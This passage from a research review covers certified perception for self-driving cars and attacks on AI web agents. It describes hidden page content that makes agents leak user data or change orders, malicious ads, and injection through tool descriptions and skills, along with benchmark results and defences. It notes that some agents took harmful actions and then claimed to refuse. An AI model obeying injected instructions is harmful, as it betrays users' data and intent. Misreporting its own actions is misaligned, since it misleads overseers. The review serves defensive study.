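Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify perception instead. Their question is whether a system will still detect the car ahead if that car turns by up to 30° either way, or is anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. The method adds random noise to the camera image and laser-scanner points many times, then takes the median output. If the image changes by at most M_x and the points by at most M_p, the new median cannot fall below the old output at percentile

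q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

where σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root equals 1, for example, the new median is at least the old 16th percentile.

A 30° turn changes the input too much for one such step to give a useful bound. Huang and colleagues therefore cut the range into slices of 0.1° and took 1,000 noisy samples per slice, or 600,000 per scene. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence and assumes that the input changes smoothly enough within a slice. The table shows the share of 62 scenes with a guarantee for each kind of change. A box counts as accurate if its overlap with the true box is more than half of their combined volume.

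| Detector (sensors) | Turning: car detected | Turning: accurate box | Distance: car detected | Distance: accurate box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
| SECOND (laser) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four detectors scored 100% on unaltered scenes. Huang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors makes detection more robust, but this depends on the design. FocalsConv has a perfect detection guarantee for turning but none for distance, where the camera-only system does better.

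Adding noise can make detection worse. At the worst angle tried for turns of up to 20°, the unmodified CLOCs detected the car in every scene, while the version with added noise detected it in only half. At 30°, noise raised the detection rate from 3.23% to 50%. The sampling needed for the certificate mostly happens before the system goes into use. The certificate covers only detection, so a car that detects the vehicle ahead could still fail to brake.

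### From simulation to the road

SafeBench, DiffScene and ChatScene all ran their driving tests in the CARLA simulator, on small programs that had also learned to drive there, so their collision rates don't estimate how often self-driving cars would crash on real roads. The programs in ChatScene and in SafeBench's main results received the same four numbers as input, which gave them no direct information about a pedestrian stepping out from the side. A car with cameras and laser scanners might see that pedestrian, so some crashes may reflect missing information more than bad decisions.

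DiffScene's scenes also worked on programs other than the one used to create them, which suggests that the programs share weaknesses. But scenes transfer much more easily from one simulated program to another than to a commercial car. COMMIT's guarantees are similarly limited because they apply to CARLA scenes with images of just 64 by 87 pixels.

Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers optimised an object's shape on a computer, 3D-printed it and put it on a road, where detection software failed to notice it. This is some evidence that simulated attacks on perception can work in the real world, but little evidence that simulated traffic is realistic. Some newer scene generators learn from nuScenes, a dataset of driving recorded on real roads, instead of from simulations. This should make the traffic more realistic, though the crashes are still simulated.

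Xu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that SafeBench cannot exactly reproduce real conditions and that track tests are necessary before deployment. They also named two more complete driving systems to test next, Baidu's Apollo and Openpilot. However, ChatScene and DiffScene again tested only reinforcement learning programs.

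## Attacks on web agents and tests of agent security

Xu's studies of web agents tested commercial models on saved copies of real websites, which was closer to real use than the driving tests. In two attacks from 2024, someone has tampered with a web page that an agent is using.

### Stealing personal data

Anyone who books a flight through an agent has to give it a name, an email address and perhaps a card number. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could steal such details by tampering with a web page. Their Environmental Injection Attack hides content on the page that leads the agent to type the user's data where the attacker can collect it. The agent then continues the task, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

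The team selected 177 action steps from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on 137 real websites. The steps all involved personal data, but the team used invented data and offline copies of the pages. The agent was SeeAct, a research system that can run on different vision-language models. SeeAct first looks at a screenshot and describes its next action in words. It then searches the page's code for the right element, such as a text box. Hidden content does not appear in the screenshot, so it can mislead only the search.

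With OpenAI's GPT-4V as the model, the attack obtained a specific piece of data in up to 70% of steps. It never obtained the user's whole request, such as where and when they wanted to fly, because SeeAct had already chosen what to type based on the screenshot. When the team made the added content faintly visible, the rate for whole requests rose to as much as 16%.

The 70% figure comes from the best of 24 versions of the attack on GPT-4V. The worst succeeded in 4% of steps, and the average was about 42%.

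The 16% result for stealing the full request is arguably the more important one, because the user gives that request only to the agent. Liao and colleagues point out that someone who controls a page can already use ordinary malicious code to steal what people type into it. Even for typed data, though, the new attack may be harder to detect. VirusTotal, a malware scanner, flagged none of the tampered pages, which the team attributes to the attack's use of harmless-looking language.

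Stronger models leaked more, with highest rates of 16% for a small version of the open model LLaVA, 49% for a large version and 70% for GPT-4V. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable. But the small model got only 10% of steps right without an attack, compared with 78% for GPT-4V, so its low leak rate may just reflect how poorly it performs in general.

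A careful person watching the agent could sometimes catch the attack, because the team inserted the hidden content automatically, which could leave odd white space on the page. An attacker can avoid this with more effort, and the team made five tampered pages that look almost the same as the originals. These examples don't measure how often people would notice the attack.

Liao and colleagues suggest matching supervision to the task. An agent might ask permission before entering personal data but work more freely when looking things up. But they also note that a user who books a flight while driving can't watch the screen, and that a search can itself be private.

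### Changing the agent's actions

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024) followed work on attacks that steal data with *AdvWeb*, an attack that changes what the agent does. They posted the paper in October 2024 and published it as *AdvAgent* at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

The paper defines an agent's action as a triplet (o, r, e) of an operation, its argument and a page element. To buy Microsoft shares, for example, an agent types (o) "Microsoft" (r) into the stock box (e). The attacker wants the action (o, r_adv, e), which changes only the argument, so the agent types "NVIDIA" into the same box.

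The attacker has black-box access to the agent and can change only the page's code, from h to h_adv. The attack must also meet two requirements:

- **Stealth:** the page looks the same to a person. If I(h) is the image that the code h produces, then I(h_adv) = I(h).
- **Control:** the attacker can switch to another target, such as Apple, by substituting the name, with no further training.

The team trained a language model on the agent's reactions to write the hidden text. The model learned first from successful attempts, then from comparing them with failed ones. Including the failures raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4V from 69.5% to 97.5%, because changing a single word could decide whether an attempt worked.

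The team used 440 Mind2Web tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking, with 240 for training and 200 for testing. The table shows average attack success rates against SeeAct with two models.

| Method | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent-Attack | 45.4% | 25.0% |
| InjecAgent | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| AdvAgent | 97.5% | 99.8% |

AdvAgent had an advantage over the other methods because it was the only one trained against the target agent, on tasks from the same four domains. GCG needs access to a model's internals, so the team ran it on an open model and applied the results to the target agent. People wrote the Agent-Attack prompts for GPT-4V agents, and GPT-4 wrote the InjecAgent prompts.

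Xu and colleagues found that attacks were much less effective on an agent they had not been practiced on. Only 18% of the attacks that had worked on the GPT-4V agent succeeded on the Gemini one. But when the team changed the attacks' target, 98.5% of them still worked on the GPT-4V agent.

The 97.5% success rate is for single steps. An attack counts as successful if the agent's next action exactly matches the attacker's triplet, so typing the wrong company's name can count even if the agent never buys the shares. Xu and colleagues chose this measure because agents at the time rarely completed whole tasks, and they call for tests of complete tasks in live environments. Syros, Rose and colleagues also criticize AdvAgent's evaluation in *MUZZLE* because it used only static copies of pages.

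Xu and colleagues also tested three defences on the Gemini agent, but not on the GPT-4V one. The defences change the agent's prompt, for example by warning it about injected instructions. The average attack success rate fell from 99.8% to between 88.8% and 89.8%. Nearly all of the improvement was in finance, where the rate fell to around 60%, while it stayed above 93% in the other three domains.

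Both models are more than two years old, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the same attack would work on a current agent.

### How much access would an attacker have?

Both attacks require control over a page's code. In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of assumption unrealistic. They criticise the Environmental Injection Attack by name for letting the attacker edit a site's code. They cite AdvWeb more briefly, as one of several attacks that modify pages, and note that an attacker could not place its invisible content through an advertisement.

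Wang and colleagues propose buying an ad instead. An advertiser can supply text, images and a link, but no code, and doesn't know what the user has asked for. In one set of tests, the agent clicked the malicious ad in 93.5% of tasks with GPT-4o and 66.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It never clicked an ordinary coffee ad with either model. People could see the ads too, but they argue that this visibility matters less when nobody is watching the agent.

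This attacker needs less access, but a click achieves less than a stolen request or a changed order because the attacker still has to mislead the agent on the next page. The team inserted the ads with its own software, so the experiment doesn't show that an advertising network would accept them.

Liao, Xu and their co-authors describe two ways an attacker might control a page. The site's developer could be malicious, or an honest developer could build the site with a contaminated software library. For the second case, they cite the backdoor discovered in XZ Utils, a library widely used in Linux. That incident shows attackers do contaminate trusted software, though it didn't involve web agents.

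The assumption is therefore possible but demanding. It also weakens the case that agents create the danger, because someone who can rewrite a trading page could alter the order without an agent. Attacks that require less power are stronger evidence of a problem specific to agents. In MUZZLE, the attacker can post comments or send messages like any other user but can't change the site's code. Syros and colleagues still found 44 attacks across four web applications and tested them from start to finish in a sandbox.

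### The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

Attacks can reach a model through channels other than web pages. AdvWave, for example, used audio. The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform covers a much wider range of agent work, with more than 50 simulated environments modelled on services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Xu led the medical service domain, one of the platform's 14 domains.

The benchmark has 6,682 tasks. Of these, 2,806 are ordinary jobs that measure whether an agent is useful. Another 1,998 are indirect attacks, in which a third party tries to divert an agent working for an honest user. The remaining 1,878 are direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. As in PolyGuard, many of the risks tested are drawn from published policies and regulations.

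A program judges each attack by checking what changed, for example whether an unauthorised payment went through. Some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it in their final reply, so a check of that reply alone could count them as safe.

An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to find an attack that worked against an agent running GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues kept the successful attacks, selected good ones by hand and replayed them against other agents. The results measure how well attacks that succeeded against one agent work against others. Success rates might be higher for an attacker who adapted to each agent and would be lower for a crude one. When the team asked agents directly to carry out the malicious goals, almost all of them refused.

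A harness, or framework, is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls its actions. The team tested four: Anthropic's Claude Code, the assistant OpenClaw, and agent-building kits from OpenAI and Google.

| Framework | Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
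| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent against both kinds of attack. Their figures support this only for direct attacks, since indirect attacks succeeded less often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. GPT-OSS-120B also looks fairly safe against indirect attacks, but it completed barely a third of its ordinary tasks. Like the small LLaVA model, it may often have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted.

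Rates varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. Claude Code's rate for direct attacks was 5.5% in finance but 75.1% in Xu's medical domain, its worst result. For indirect attacks in the browser domain, the closest to Xu's earlier work, rates ranged from 4.5% for Claude Code to 62.2% for Google's framework.

The success rate also depended on where the attacker hid the instructions. With Google's framework, 26.7% of attacks succeeded through the agent's environment, such as emails or web pages, compared with 63.4% through descriptions of its tools and 83.3% through its skills, which are stored instructions for particular jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat emails and web pages as outside material but trust their tools and skills more.

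### Protection outside the model

Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training and warnings in the prompt are not enough. They want controls in and around the harness, such as running tools in a sandbox, checking the consequences of an action before taking it, and separating trusted instructions from other text. In *Guarding the Age of Agents*, Li (2025) also argued that the model is only a small part of what needs protecting. Some of the platform's authors, including Li, work at Virtue AI, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

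The team's best evidence that the harness affects security comes from running GPT-5.2 in two harnesses. Moving it from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks by 20.2 percentage points and that of indirect attacks by 11.1, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by only 2 points. Chen and colleagues say that the harness played the dominant role for most of the agents they tested. This is too strong for indirect attacks, because replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 within OpenClaw cut their success rate by 17.9 points, more than changing the harness did.

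Independent work supports the more modest claim that both the harness and the model matter. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reused web pages from the Environmental Injection Attack study and other sources. They paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task and counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could do the harmless version, so that incompetent agents would not look safe. Attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time on open-source web agents and less often on commercial ones. The harness, the model and the combination of the two all had statistically significant effects.

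Warnings in the prompt did not reliably stop the attacks in these studies. Three different warnings made almost no difference to the Environmental Injection Attack. In AdInject, general warnings left the click rate above 92%, and a warning about the exact button on the ad only cut it to 56.9%.

A separate detector can screen a page before the agent acts on it. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors and found that some were good at catching explicit instructions, but they largely missed attacks without any. This is a particular problem for detecting the Environmental Injection Attack, because 186 of its 248 text samples contained no explicit instruction.

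Other defences limit what the untrusted parts of a page can do to the agent. One such system, *Prismata* (2026), reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% in tests. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%, so it still failed most of them even when few attacks succeeded.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) argues that a defence that relies on the model to resist attacks can't be more dependable than the model. The paper therefore tests its system, INTACT, with a model told to obey injected instructions. INTACT assumes that the attacker controls only part of a page and needs the agent's help to do any damage. This assumption fits someone who posts a malicious comment, but not the attacker in Xu's two 2024 studies, who can rewrite the page itself.
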